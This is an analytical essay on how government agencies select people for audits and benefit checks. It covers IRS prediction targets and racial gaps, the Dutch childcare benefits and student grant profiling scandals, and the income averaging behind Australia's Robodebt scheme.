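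Suppose a waiter's return has a 97% chance of a $1,000 error and a surgeon's has a 70% chance of a $40,000 error. A classifier ranks the waiter first, while a regression model ranks by expected error and puts the surgeon first, at $28,000 against $970. Because so few returns can be audited, a classifier fills the list with near-certain cases. Black and colleagues suggest that errors are harder to predict with certainty at high incomes, even though they are more common there. A more accurate classifier finds near-certain cases better, so improving its accuracy can move audits further from the largest debts.

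If the IRS chose audits by predicted amount, about 262,000 of the 1,125,000 would find nothing, compared with 39,000 under the random forest classifier. Whether an extra $7 billion justifies this depends partly on how much an audit burdens a taxpayer who did nothing wrong, which the study doesn't measure. But random audits miss some evasion by the rich, so the revenue estimate for the amount model may be too low.

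### Why fairness constraints did worse than a new target

A standard remedy for uneven outcomes is to keep the prediction target but constrain the model during training. The team tried three constraints on the random forest classifier, using ten income groups. **Demographic parity** requires the same audit rate in every group. **Equal true positive rates** requires that people whose returns are wrong have the same chance of an audit in every group. **Equalized odds** adds the same requirement for people whose returns are right.

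Revenue fell from $3.1 billion to $2.8 billion under demographic parity, $0.7 billion under equal true positive rates and $0.5 billion under equalized odds. The share of audits that find nothing rose to 8.0%, 12.4% and 13.6%, respectively. The paper's text says this share decreased, but its figures show an increase. The conditions also did not hold for the final audit list. The model trained for demographic parity still selected taxpayers from the ten groups at different rates. Training constrains predictions across all taxpayers, while the selection rule uses only the very top of the ranking, so two groups can have similar predictions on average while most of one group falls just below the cutoff.

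The team then constrained the audit list itself so that audit rates could not fall as income rose. This reduced revenue by only about $50 million. But the resulting audit rates did no more than meet the condition, staying flat from the fourth income decile upwards.

Under all these constraints, the model still predicts the chance of any error above $200. The constraints can move audits between income groups, but within each group a return with a near-certain $300 error still ranks above one with a probable $30,000 error. Predicting the amount instead changes the ranking within groups as well as between them, which is how the regression model could both bring in more money and audit more high earners.

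### When the limit is money

The comparison changes if the agency has a fixed budget instead of a fixed number of audits. Black and colleagues set the budget at $125 million, their estimate of what the IRS spent on examiners' time for audits in an average year. Auditing everyone on the regression model's list would have cost four times that budget. Auditing a taxpayer in the top tenth of incomes can cost 41 times as much as the cheapest kind of audit.

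If the agency works down the regression model's list until the audit budget runs out, it finds $2.2 billion, less than the $3.7 billion from the random forest classifier. If it ranks returns by predicted amount per dollar of audit cost, it finds $21.1 billion, but almost all the audits fall on people with low incomes. Ranking this way concentrates audits on them with every model the team tried, whether it predicts the chance or the amount, so a limit on spending can undo the effect of a better target.

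The $21.1 billion is probably far too high, because the simulation combines the errors found in thorough random audits with the cost of much briefer ordinary ones. Hertz raised the same objection to the revenue estimates in the racial study. The ordinary audits also cost little partly because the IRS disallows claims when nobody answers. Black and colleagues cite a study of EITC mail audits in which up to 75% ended against the taxpayer because the taxpayer didn't reply, the mail was undeliverable or the response was insufficient.

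Other evidence suggests that auditing the rich can bring in more money, even after costs. *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2025) uses the IRS's internal accounts and enforcement logs to estimate that another dollar spent auditing people above the 90th income percentile brings in more than $12, compared with $5 for people below the median.

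### A correction about race

In the 2022 study, the simple classifier, which was closest to the IRS's own method, produced audit rates that rose roughly with income. Black and colleagues therefore suspected that the IRS's high audit rates at low incomes came from policy and modeling choices other than yes-or-no prediction. They had no access to the agency's exact models, and they did not separate overclaimed credits from unreported income.

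In January 2023, Elzayn and colleagues released a working paper version of their study on race and tax audits, and yes-or-no prediction became a popular explanation for the higher audit rate of Black taxpayers. The paper's abstract lists three policies that tend to raise that rate: minimizing the **no-change rate** (the share of audits that leave the tax bill as it was), targeting overclaimed credits, and limiting audits of complex EITC returns.

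Many summaries emphasized the no-change rate. Stanford HAI's *IRS Disproportionately Audits Black Taxpayers* (2023) explains that a model predicting the likelihood of at least $100 in underreporting would select more Black taxpayers, as the IRS did, while one predicting the amount would select fewer. Bryant and Huang's *New Evidence on Racial Disparities in IRS Audit Selection* (2023) draws the same contrast but warns that the IRS's actual targets are unknown. *Disproportionate IRS Auditing of Black Taxpayers Shows Importance of Expanded Enforcement*, from the advocacy newsletter 4taxfairness, says the IRS would audit more white EITC recipients if its computers selected returns by the revenue at stake instead of by whether they were correct.

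The 2024 revision, which became the journal article, no longer mentions the no-change rate in its abstract. In an appendix, Elzayn and colleagues report yes-or-no models for both kinds of unpaid tax, again with a threshold of $100. For total underreporting, Black claimants' audit rate relative to others was higher when the model predicted yes or no than when it predicted the amount, as in the working paper. But for credit overclaims, predicting yes or no gave the smaller racial gap. Other thresholds made no systematic difference. Because the evidence indicates that the IRS was pursuing credit overclaims, the team concludes that predicting yes or no instead of the amount does not appear to explain the gap.

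The working paper's comparison was sound for total underreporting, but the summaries applied it to an agency that was looking for overclaimed credits. The mistake matters for policy because these simulations suggest that the racial gap would grow if the IRS kept looking for overclaimed credits but switched from predicting the chance to predicting the amount. This is probably because the largest overclaims tend to involve wrongly claimed children, an error more common on Black claimants' returns, whereas a yes-or-no model gives small overclaims of every kind the same weight as large ones.

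### How the IRS judged its own selections

*IRS Audit Selection Processes for Returns Claiming Refundable Credits* (2024), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) review for the Senate, found that the no-change rate was one of the IRS's four objectives in planning these audits. The review also found that the IRS used the rate as its main measure of how well the Dependent Database, the system that selects most audited EITC returns, was working.

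The IRS counted an audit as a "change" even if the taxpayer sent too little proof or never answered. GAO warns that because planners use past results to decide on future audits, the IRS could audit more of the kinds of returns whose filers tend not to answer, whether or not their claims are wrong. Since Black taxpayers are less likely to answer, this could widen the racial gap.

Some of the Dependent Database's risk scores differed by sex, and the IRS had not updated them since 2001. FedScoop reports that GAO classes the system as "first-wave" AI, meaning expert knowledge written into a computer program. The distinction between classification and regression fits only part of the system, because people wrote many of its rules by hand. The IRS agreed to all six of GAO's recommendations, which included calculating the no-change rate without unanswered audits and using additional performance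 measures.

### What the IRS changed

By then the IRS (2023) had promised, in a September 2023 letter to the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee, to "substantially" reduce mail audits focused on the EITC and three other refundable credits in the 2024 fiscal year. The agency also said it had changed how its risk scores use information about where children live, and that it was testing two alternative ways of selecting EITC returns.

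Auditing fewer EITC claimants can shrink the racial gap in audit rates, but only changing how the IRS selects whom to audit can change the ratio between the rates. If the IRS had halved its 2014 audit rates for both Black and other claimants, the gap would have fallen from 1.96 percentage points to 0.98, but Black claimants would still have been nearly three times as likely as others to be audited.

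The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, the agency's watchdog, examined the results in TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025). It confirmed that the IRS had cut EITC audits significantly. It also describes three changes to selection:

- **A new scoring model**, in use since the 2024 processing year, largely replaced the old one but still works through the Dependent Database.
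- **A machine learning pilot on credit eligibility** would compete with the Dependent Database and replace its existing rules and filters. The IRS expected to start it in the 2025 fiscal year and to have results about a year later.
- **A machine learning pilot on business expenses** began in August 2024. It selects returns that claim refundable credits and report business expenses, and it uses only mail audits.

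The eligibility pilot is meant to predict the old target more accurately. That could reduce the part of the gap that comes from prediction errors, but not the part that comes from looking for overclaimed credits. The business pilot comes closer to a new target, and the IRS told TIGTA that giving priority to larger businesses may reduce the share of Black taxpayers among those eligible for audit. But it checks expenses, which a taxpayer can document by mail, and not hidden income, so it could still miss a roofer who left most of his earnings off his return.

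The agency and the Social Security Administration also filled in many of the parents' Social Security numbers missing from children's records, particularly mothers' numbers. According to TIGTA, fathers' numbers are still often missing, more often for Black and Hispanic fathers than for white fathers.

### What is known about the present target

In May 2025 the IRS still had no measurable goal for reducing the racial gap. It told TIGTA that it had preliminarily analyzed the new scoring model's selections by race, but that publishing findings would be premature until most of the audits had closed. It planned to compare future results with the published estimates, and agreed to define measures of success and to monitor the demographics of audit selection every year. Preliminary results from the business pilot were due in June 2025.

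In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order on racial equity that had led to the Stanford project, and the IRS lost a large part of its staff that year. A 2022 Treasury directive against using new funding to raise audit rates for households earning under $400,000 was still in effect when TIGTA asked about it.

The public descriptions are consistent with several prediction targets. IRS managers told TIGTA that their goal is to select taxpayers "based solely on the taxpayers' noncompliance risk", which could mean the chance of an error or its size, and could cover only credits or all unpaid tax. GAO reports that the IRS judged a pilot of a new scoring model by the revenue its audits brought in, but the model may have been trained to predict something else. The evidence best supports the reading that most EITC selection is still designed to find people who claim credits in error,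 since the new scoring model runs inside a system built for that purpose. The inputs that drive the scores, their weights and the cutoffs remain confidential.

Staff losses could also change the effective objective even if the model stays the same. The budget simulation by Black and colleagues suggests that a smaller IRS would rely more on cheap mail audits of people with low incomes if it tried to get the most from each dollar it spends on examiners.

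## Dutch childcare benefits and student grants: nationality as an input and as a correlate

The Dutch tax office knew the nationality of everyone who applied for childcare benefit, whereas the IRS does not know taxpayers' race. For years the Dutch office used nationality in a model that chose which applications to check. After it removed nationality from the model, people without a Dutch passport were still over-represented among the applicants with the highest scores, probably because other inputs were correlated with nationality. The Dutch agency that pays student grants used no nationality data but still checked students with a migration background more often than others.

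### How a small error became a large debt

Childcare benefit covers part of what working or studying parents spend on registered childcare. The share ranges from a third for the richest families to 96% for the poorest, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). Toeslagen, the tax office's benefits division, pays the money in advance based on what parents report and works out the final amount after the year ends. Parents who received too much have to pay back the difference.

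Until October 2019, Toeslagen often reclaimed far more than the difference. In a letter to parliament of 8 December 2021 (*Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën*), the finance ministry acknowledged that officials could reject an entire claim because some information was missing or the parent had not paid a small part of her own contribution. If a single mother's childcare cost €12,000 a year, the benefit covered €11,000, and she paid the childcare centre €900 instead of €1,000, she could owe Toeslagen the full €11,000. Parents with low incomes received the largest benefits, so they risked the largest repayments.

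Officials then labelled some of these parents as owing the money through intent or gross negligence. The law required proof, but for years officials applied the label automatically to debts above a threshold, which Amnesty puts at €3,000. Parents with the label could not get a repayment plan adjusted to their income. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights' *Vooronderzoek naar de vermeende discriminerende effecten van de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen* (2022) cites a later sample in which an estimated 94% of the labels were unjustified.

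The scandal affected tens of thousands of families and brought down the Dutch cabinet in January 2021. By May 2026 the government had spent more than €9 billion on compensation, according to DutchNews' *Discrimination test stays voluntary despite commission’s push* (2026). The repayment rule was not part of any model and would have ruined families however Toeslagen chose them, but it made selection for a check much riskier than the word "check" suggests.

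### What the model learned to predict

Toeslagen used its risk classification model from April 2013 to November 2019, for childcare benefit and rent benefit. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021) of 26 November explains that staff gave the model thousands of examples of correct and incorrect applications, and it learned which characteristics distinguished them. The target variable was therefore whether an application was incorrect, and the label was an official's conclusion about a past application.

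Most of the early examples were applications that officials had already checked by hand. Some came from a register of fraud signals. As the model went into use, Toeslagen added the results of checks the model had prompted, along with some randomly chosen applications. The random cases should have reduced the problem of selective labels, but the ministry does not say how many there were, so it is hard to tell by how much.

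Another weakness of the labels was that an official could wrongly lower a benefit if the parent did not send requested documents or Toeslagen failed to record them properly. Toeslagen trained the model on the conclusions of these checks, so it may have learned to flag parents who struggle with paperwork as well as parents whose claims were wrong. The strict reading of the law also put a parent who was €100 short on her contribution in the same category as one who had claimed for a child who did not exist.

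The model used several dozen indicators, including income, age, the number of children, whether the applicant had a partner, existing benefit debts, the type of childcare, and the distance between home and the childcare centre. Toeslagen's staff chose which indicators to give the model, and training set the weights and cutoffs. A small parental contribution, for example, often raised the score. The effect of one indicator could also depend on another. Two people registered at an address might be a parent and child or a childless couple, so the model combined the number of people registered there with the number of children living there.

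Each month, before paying out, Toeslagen gave every application a score between 0 and 1. The average was 0.05, and more than 90% scored below 0.2. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) reported in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (July 2020) that the hundred highest-scoring applications went to officials. According to Toeslagen, officials in principle checked everything above 0.8 and then worked down the list. In both accounts, the number of checks depended on how many staff were free. Applications were exempt if nothing in them had changed or if officials had recently checked them.

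The officials did not know the score or the reason for the selection. This kept the score from influencing their judgement, but they also could not explain to parents why they were asking for documents, or notice that an indicator kept selecting the wrong people. Meanwhile, new applicants waited for their money, sometimes for months, and parents who had asked for an increase kept receiving the old amount.

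### Fraud teams, a blacklist and a rule about large amounts

Accounts of the scandal often attribute all of it to the algorithm, although Toeslagen had several other ways of choosing people to check.

CAF, short for Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators, was a team set up in 2013 to find organized fraud. Its investigations usually started with a suspicion about a childcare agency, and Toeslagen could then examine every parent who used that agency. Staff searched databases to find the parents, and in some searches they asked for nationality. In two cases they requested a list of all applicants with a particular nationality. In July 2013 a staff member also ordered monthly counts of applications by nationality to spot sudden increases, but Toeslagen later deleted nearly all the results.

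The **FSV** (Fraude Signalering Voorziening) was the tax office's register of fraud signals, often called a blacklist. It contained almost 250,000 people, some with proven fraud and others only suspected of it. Toeslagen's staff entered people by hand. They also put about half of those registered on a supervision list, so every new application or change they made went to an official for years. The ministry says it is unclear why some people ended up on this list and others did not.

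A separate rule, "high benefit, high risk", selected anyone whose childcare benefit would exceed a certain yearly amount. It needed no training data, but it was likely to select the poorest parents more often because they receive the largest benefits for the same childcare.

These systems were less separate than they appear. The model was trained in 2013 on cases from the register that preceded the FSV, and later it was trained on checks of people on the supervision list. If prejudice influenced whom staff put on that list, it could have reached the model through the labels. The team that helped decide when to open a CAF investigation had also been adding the model's risk scores to its assessments. The ministry told parliament in December 2021 that CAF investigations did not use the model, but the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022) withdrew that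 statement in April of that year. Toeslagen had also used the scores to choose addresses for joint inspections with other agencies and in work on terrorist financing.

Amnesty also writes that the tax office had to prove the value of its data-driven fraud detection by seizing enough money to cover the costs, and that this created a "perverse incentive" to seize as much as possible. It cites the 2020 parliamentary inquiry for the need to cover costs, and articles in the Dutch newspaper Trouw and The Economist for the incentive. The ministry's account neither confirms nor refutes this, so the claim rests on Amnesty's reading of the inquiry and on press reports. The ministry describes staff capacity as the limit on the number of checks and mentions that interim evaluations looked at the model's proceeds, among other things, but an agency can track proceeds without requiring its teams to cover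 their costs.

If fraud teams did have such a target, it would explain the harsh treatment of parents better than it explains which applications the model selected. The score estimated whether an application was incorrect, regardless of the amount involved. Pressure to bring in money would have mattered more afterwards, when an official could either correct a small error or reclaim a whole year's benefit.

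### Nationality as an input

One of the indicators was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no". Anyone with a Dutch passport counted as a "yes", including people with a second nationality. Everyone else counted as a "no", whether Swedish, Moroccan or Bulgarian, and a "no" raised the score. A "no" alone could not put an application at the top of the list, because a high score required several indicators.

The ministry gives two reasons for including nationality. In the "Bulgarian fraud", which came to light around the time Toeslagen was building the model, a criminal group brought people from Bulgaria to the Netherlands, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. Toeslagen's staff also had the impression that foreign applicants found the forms difficult and made more mistakes. The indicator thus treated both organized fraud and honest people's need for help as grounds for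 suspicion. The deputy national ombudsman questioned it as early as 2013 and, after Toeslagen explained the rules, concluded that they were not discriminatory in design but could be in effect.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found in 2020 that Toeslagen had broken the law by keeping records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities, using nationality in the model, and using it in the search for organized fraud. It judged the last two practices to be discriminatory as well. Nationality is legitimately relevant to childcare benefit, since foreigners must be living in the country lawfully to receive it. But the model had no indicator for lawful residence, so it was using nationality to predict behaviour rather than to check that condition. The authority later fined the finance minister €2.75 million, the Dutch technology site Computable reported.

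The authority found documents showing the indicator in use from March 2016 to October 2018, while the tax office says it was in use from 2013. Toeslagen removed it from the childcare model because it no longer improved the predictions, and from the rent model after April 2019. According to the Ministerie van Financiën, the training data by then included more correct applications from people without Dutch nationality. Better information for applicants, some of it in other languages, may have reduced their errors. It is also possible that the first training cases exaggerated the difference between them and Dutch applicants, and that random checks and later examples corrected this. The ministry's account does not distinguish between these explanations.

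### Eight times the odds

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights obtained records on everyone who received childcare benefit in 2014 (about 528,000 people) and 2018 (about 664,000). It compared recipients of Dutch descent with those of foreign descent. The second group included anyone with a foreign nationality, even if they also had Dutch nationality, and anyone registered in the Dutch population records as an immigrant since 1989.

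| Type of check | Dutch descent | Foreign descent | Ratio of rates | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, 2014 | 0.33% | 2.69% | 8.2 | 8.39 |
| Model, 2018 | 0.16% | 0.91% | 5.7 | 5.74 |
| CAF investigation, 2014 | 0.07% | 1.05% | 15 | 16.10 |
| High-benefit rule, 2014 | 0.48% | 2.63% | 5.5 | 5.60 |
| All checks studied, 2014 | 11.03% | 21.38% | 1.9 | 2.19 |
| All checks studied, 2018 | 18.33% | 23.02% | 1.3 | 1.33 |

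The Institute reported its results as odds ratios. The odds of selection are the number of people selected divided by the number not selected. In 2014, the model selected 269 of every 10,000 recipients of foreign descent, so their odds were 269 to 9,731. For recipients of Dutch descent, the odds were 33 to 9,967. The odds ratio is the first divided by the second, which is about 8.35, or 8.39 with unrounded figures.

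An odds ratio of 8.39 does not mean that people were 8.39 times as likely to be selected. For that, one divides the rates, and 2.69% is about 8.2 times 0.33%. If p is the selection rate for people of foreign descent and q the rate for people of Dutch descent, then

odds ratio = (p / q) × (1 − q) / (1 − p).

When selection is rare, the second factor is close to 1, so the odds ratio nearly equals the ratio of selection rates. *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often*, an NL Times article, was therefore nearly right to report "eight times more likely" for the model. The odds ratio exaggerates the difference in rates when selection is common. For all the checks together in 2014, the Institute describes people of foreign descent as selected 2.19 times more often, but 2.19 is the odds ratio, and the rates differ by a factor of only 1.9.

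Neither ratio measures how many people the model affected. In 2014 it selected fewer than 3% of recipients of foreign descent for checks. Most checks came from the routine settlement of final amounts, where the groups differed much less. CAF had the largest ratio, which is a reason not to blame the model alone for the unequal treatment.

Under European case law, a considerably higher rate for one group can be enough to presume indirect discrimination. According to Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, the Institute decided what counts as considerable by imagining two groups of equal size and asking how 100 selected people would be divided between them. The smallest odds ratio the Institute found for the model, CAF or the high-benefit rule in either year was 3.52, which gives 78 people of foreign descent and 22 of Dutch descent. It considered this a large enough shift. For the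 model in 2014, the same calculation gives 89 and 11.

The Institute concluded that there was a presumption of indirect discrimination on grounds of race, so the tax office must prove otherwise in each individual case. The data protection authority had found discrimination by nationality but not by race. The Institute did not study the causes. It found that the gap for all checks together persisted when it compared parents of the same sex, with the same type of childcare or with a similar number of children. It did not compare parents with the same income, and it had no measure of how often each group made mistakes.

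### Nationality as a correlate

The Institute's tables nevertheless contain a good test of how much the citizenship indicator mattered. The indicator had the same value for a person with Dutch and Turkish passports as for a person with only a Dutch one. If it had been the whole explanation, the model would have selected dual nationals about as often as other Dutch citizens. In 2014 the model selected 1.43% of dual nationals, compared with 0.43% of people without a second nationality. In 2018 the figures were 0.60% and 0.20%, so other inputs must have raised dual nationals' scores in both years.

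People without Dutch nationality had still higher rates, at 3.83% in 2014 compared with 0.48% for Dutch citizens. The indicator probably accounts for some of that difference, but foreign nationals may also have differed from dual nationals in income, family situation or time in the country.

A second test uses scores from 2019, after Toeslagen had removed the indicator from the childcare model. At an advisory committee's request, Toeslagen examined the thousand highest scores from one month of that year. People without Dutch nationality were still over-represented, as were single parents, families with incomes under €20,000, city dwellers, and parents who used many hours of childcare or lived far from it. Officials did not check everyone with a high score, so the results show how the model ranked people but not exactly who was checked.

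The ministry then compared people whom officials had checked between 2014 and 2019 with all recipients. Across both benefits, officials had checked about 79,000 people selected by the model. According to one of the annexes, *Overzicht van de analyse op de uitkomsten van het risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, 23% of the selected childcare applicants had a partner, compared with 86% of all recipients. Their average welfare payment was €1,172, compared with €123 overall. The child lived with the applicant in 91% of selected cases and 99% overall. Selection was therefore closely associated with poverty and single parenthood, which may be more common among people of foreign descent.

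At least one other input was a more direct trait proxy. The model used the age of a person's citizen service number, which the Dutch government assigns to every resident. According to Toeslagen's documentation, the purpose was to determine how long someone had been in the Netherlands. A recent immigrant has a much newer number than a Dutch adult who grew up there. The ministry drew attention to this indicator only in April 2022, although its letter of 26 November 2021 had discussed the citizenship indicator at length.

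The Ministerie van Financiën explained that removing one indicator from the model would also change how connected indicators affected the scores. This made it impossible to isolate the effect of a single indicator over the years. Deleting the citizenship field therefore could not guarantee that nationality would stop affecting the scores.

None of this settles whether the model selected people of foreign descent more often than their errors justified. If they made more mistakes, even a perfectly accurate model would have selected more of them. A random audit sample with results for each group would show how much of the gap came from differences in mistakes, if officials judged everyone's paperwork by the same standard. Toeslagen did check some random applications, but the ministry admitted that nobody reflected enough on the model's purpose and overall results until late 2019.

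### Student grants: the same pattern without the nationality field

Dutch students who live away from their parents receive a larger grant than those who live at home. From 2012 to 2023, DUO, the agency that pays student grants, used a risk profile to find students who claimed the larger grant but still lived with their parents. Amnesty International's November 2024 briefing *Profiled Without Protection* describes the profile, which was much simpler than the childcare model. It had three indicators: type of education, age, and distance to the parents' address.

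None of these is nationality or ethnicity, and each has some connection with whether a student lives at home. A student registered two streets from her parents, for example, might seem more likely to live with them than one who has moved across the country. The developers relied on "experiences" and "common sense" to design the profile, and DUO never evaluated whether it worked. The profile gave students in vocational education higher risk scores than students at universities and colleges, and it treated the lowest vocational levels as riskier than the higher ones.

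Caseworkers then chose among the students by hand, using further criteria such as whether someone lived alone or in student housing and how large the home was for the number of residents. Those chosen could receive an unannounced visit, and investigators might question the neighbours. A student who failed the check had to repay the extra grant and could also be fined.

After Dutch journalists reported in 2023 that the checks fell mostly on students with a migration background, the education minister halted the system and commissioned outside research. The researchers found that all three indicators correlated with migration background. Students with a non-European background were less likely to receive a low risk score and disproportionately likely to receive a high or very high one. They were also disproportionately likely to get a home visit. The manual criteria probably contributed to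 this, so removing the algorithm alone might not have closed the gap in home visits.

One possible explanation is that students with a migration background are more often in vocational education and more often live near their parents. The three indicators would then be unintended trait proxies. DUO had no good answer to the separate question of whether they were also good target proxies for misuse.

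In March 2024 the government apologized for indirect discrimination. That October, a district court annulled a decision against one student because DUO had used a discriminatory profile to select the student. The data protection authority also found the algorithm discriminatory. In November the minister announced that the government would reverse every decision based on the system and had set aside €61 million to repay the students. Students who had in fact been living with their parents would also be repaid, because the remedy depended on how DUO had selected them and not on what it had found.

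The remedy was quicker and more complete than in the childcare scandal, although DUO had never used nationality as an input. The government apologized for discrimination by migration background, which was only a correlate. Amnesty criticizes the government for not acknowledging that the profile, which used vocational education as an input, also discriminated by social and economic position.

### Errors, fraud or racial profiling

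Ministers described the childcare model as a way to protect parents from mistakes and prevent misuse, while critics called it a fraud detector or racial profiling. These descriptions can be tested against the model's target, labels and selections.

"Detected errors" is closest to the target variable, but it overstates what the model did. The model estimated which applications were likely to be incorrect, and officials decided whether they were. Officials also marked applications as incorrect for missing documents and trivial shortfalls. It is more accurate to say that the system looked for new or changed applications that resembled ones officials had previously marked as incorrect. This is also the best account of its effective objective, since it explains why poor single parents were so prominent without assuming that they made more real errors.

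"Detected fraud" is a poor name for the target, because the ministry's description of it doesn't mention intent and most of the training cases were ordinary checks. The cases from the fraud register give the phrase a little support, but that register included suspected as well as proven fraud. CAF's stated purpose was to combat fraud. The 94% error rate among people labelled with intent or gross negligence shows how poorly Toeslagen distinguished fraud from debt.

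Amnesty calls the use of nationality as a risk factor racial profiling, arguing that it reveals an assumption that people of certain nationalities are more likely to commit fraud or crime. The ministry's reference to the Bulgarian fraud supports this argument, since the ministry treated every foreign applicant as more suspect because of what one group had done. But the indicator did not distinguish between foreign nationalities or identify ethnic minorities with Dutch passports, and the staff's other reason for using it concerned honest mistakes. The searches for particular nationalities in the CAF cases fit Amnesty's description better than the model does.

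Whether "racial profiling" is the right term also depends on whether it requires race as an input, a racial motive, or only a large difference in outcomes, and legal definitions differ on this. The record supports the narrower claim that Toeslagen treated the lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk, and that in 2014 its model selected people of foreign descent about eight times as often as others. DUO did not treat nationality this way, but it also selected people of foreign descent more often than others.

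### The call for random checks

Parliament responded to the childcare scandal by setting up a State Commission against Discrimination and Racism in 2022. In an interim report of 7 May 2026, the commission called on the government to stop its current data-driven profiling. Explaining this call in an interview with the University of Amsterdam, commission member and AI researcher Sennay Ghebreab said that nobody had convincingly demonstrated that profiling works, and that agencies define success too narrowly as catching more offenders. The commission recommends checking people at random or, where possible, checking everyone.

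Besides measuring the overall error rate, random checks give every applicant the same chance of selection, and an official can explain them in one sentence. An agency can also train a model on the results, as the French family benefits agency has done. The commission adds that random checks lower the risk of paying for another compensation scheme, a reasonable point after a scandal that cost €9 billion.

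Ghebreab goes further, saying that research shows random sampling to be "just as effective, if not more effective". This is hard to accept as a general claim if effectiveness means errors found per check. Suppose the childcare model's scores were accurate probabilities. With an average score of 0.05, a hundred random checks would find about five incorrect applications, while a hundred checks on applications scoring above 0.8 would find more than eighty. The real difference was probably smaller, because the scores came from skewed and overly strict labels. But random checks would do as well only if the model had learned nothing useful. The stronger argument against using the model is that finding the extra errors was not worth the harm.

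Random selection alone would not have prevented the childcare scandal, because a mother chosen that way could still have lost €11,000 over a missing €100.

The commission repeated its call in its final report in June 2026. It criticized DUO for not properly examining the alternatives to its algorithm, according to *State Commission*, an article in Cursor, Eindhoven University of Technology's news site. The commission says the government must show that profiling is necessary and proportionate, and assess whether it has discriminatory effects, before continuing it.

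The government has only partly responded. On 19 May the home affairs minister, Pieter Heerma, refused to make the commission's discrimination test compulsory, a recommendation separate from its call to end profiling. In the test, public bodies assess their own procedures over four group sessions. Heerma said it was too new to impose on everyone and promised more than €4.3 million to encourage its use. Cursor reports that DUO is developing a new system to find students who misuse the grant, and that the education minister, Rianne Letschert, has promised an independent review before it is used. This plan is closer to the commission's conditions for continued profiling than to its call to end profiling.

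## Robodebt: a scheme with no trained model

The Australian government ran Robodebt from 2015 to 2019 to recover money from people who had received welfare benefits. Its software matched tax records to benefit records using rules that officials wrote by hand. It had no model trained on the results of past checks, and it did not give recipients risk scores. The American and Dutch systems chose people for an official to examine, but Robodebt's software could raise a debt without that examination if a recipient did not respond.

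Most of the evidence comes from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland. The Department of Human Services ("Human Services" below) paid benefits and ran the scheme, while the Department of Social Services ("Social Services") was responsible for benefit policy and legislation.

### From a year's pay to a debt

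Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, so recipients report their earnings fortnightly. Employers, however, could report an employee's pay to the tax office as a single figure for the whole year. The Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), explains how the scheme turned one into the other:

1. The system compared the pay that employers had reported with the earnings that the recipient had declared.
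2. If the two differed, Human Services told the recipient to go online and explain.
3. If she did not respond, could not explain the difference or agreed with the employer's figure, the system divided that figure evenly among the fortnights of the period the employer had given. This is **income averaging**.
4. In any fortnight where the average was more than she could earn without losing benefit, the system assumed an overpayment. The overpayments became a debt, often with a 10% penalty.
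5. Human Services took the money out of her current benefits or asked for repayments. If she still did not respond, it could send debt collectors or take her tax refund.

Suppose a woman earns nothing for the first 13 fortnights of a tax year, claims benefits and correctly reports that she has no earnings. She then finds a job, leaves benefits and earns A$26,000 over the other 13 fortnights. If her employer gave only the annual figure, averaging assigns her A$1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights, including those when she was on benefits.

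Under a simplified, invented rule, the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. An income of A$1,000 a fortnight would reduce it by A$450, so over 13 fortnights she appears to owe A$5,850, or A$6,435 with the penalty, although she actually owes nothing. The table compares her with two other invented people who spent the whole year on benefits and did break the rules.

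| Recipient | Real overpayment | Debt from averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Earned nothing while on benefits, then A$2,000 a fortnight in a job | A$0 | A$5,850 |
| Earned A$300 every fortnight, reported A$100 | A$2,600 | A$2,600 |
| Earned A$1,300 in each of four fortnights, reported nothing | A$2,000 | A$1,300 |

Averaging is reliable only when earnings are steady. It produces a false debt for the first person and leaves the third person, who hid a whole burst of income, with one-third of the money. If the first woman's employer had reported the exact dates of her job, averaging would not have assigned any of her earnings to the fortnights when she received benefits. But employers did not have to report dates more precisely than the tax year.

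A recipient could prevent this by proving what she had earned each fortnight, sometimes five years earlier. Human Services' website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed or were unhelpful, and many letters went to old addresses. Others logged on, saw that the annual figure was right and confirmed it, without any warning that the system would then average it.

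Human Services began with pilots and a manual version in 2015. It fully launched the online system in September 2016 and was soon sending 20,000 letters a week. By late January 2017, according to its own figures, 76% of the people subject to the online system had debts based on averaging, 99,404 in all. After a public outcry, the department restored a manual step before averaging, but it kept using averaging until November 2019.

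### The people averaging harmed most

Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher at the Australian National University, studied recipients' earnings for the Royal Commission and summarized the results in The Conversation. The data covered five benefits, whose recipients made up about 91% of the people the scheme reviewed between 2016 and 2019. Among recipients with earnings, income was stable over the tax year for under 3% of those on youth payments, around 5% of those on the unemployment benefit Newstart and the student payment Austudy, and between 5% and 10% of those on parenting payments. More than 80% of those with variable incomes had periods when their income differed from their average by over A$200 a fortnight.

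Students were especially exposed to averaging errors because the Australian tax year runs from July to June, while courses usually start early in the calendar year. Deanna Amato, who later challenged her debt in the Federal Court, worked full-time for the first half of a tax year, then stopped to study and claimed Austudy. Averaging spread her wages across the whole year, including the months when she was studying.

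Casual workers had a similar problem. According to official statistics, about 53% of them had pay that varied from one pay period to the next in 2014. A fruit picker who earns most of a year's income in one season and claims benefits for the rest is in much the same position as Amato. Unemployment is also often brief. In 2015–16, about 500,000 people started receiving Newstart and 325,000 stopped, and many of them would have earned wages in another part of the year.

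Whiteford's figures measure how often the assumption behind averaging was false, not how often averaging produced a false debt. If someone's earnings vary but always stay below the amount they can earn before their payment is reduced, averaging does not create a false debt. Human Services had more direct evidence from 2014, when it compared averaged debts with manual calculations and just over 95% of them differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Some of those differences may have been small, and they may have gone in either direction, but a method that so rarely matches the manual calculation is not a sound basis for billing people.

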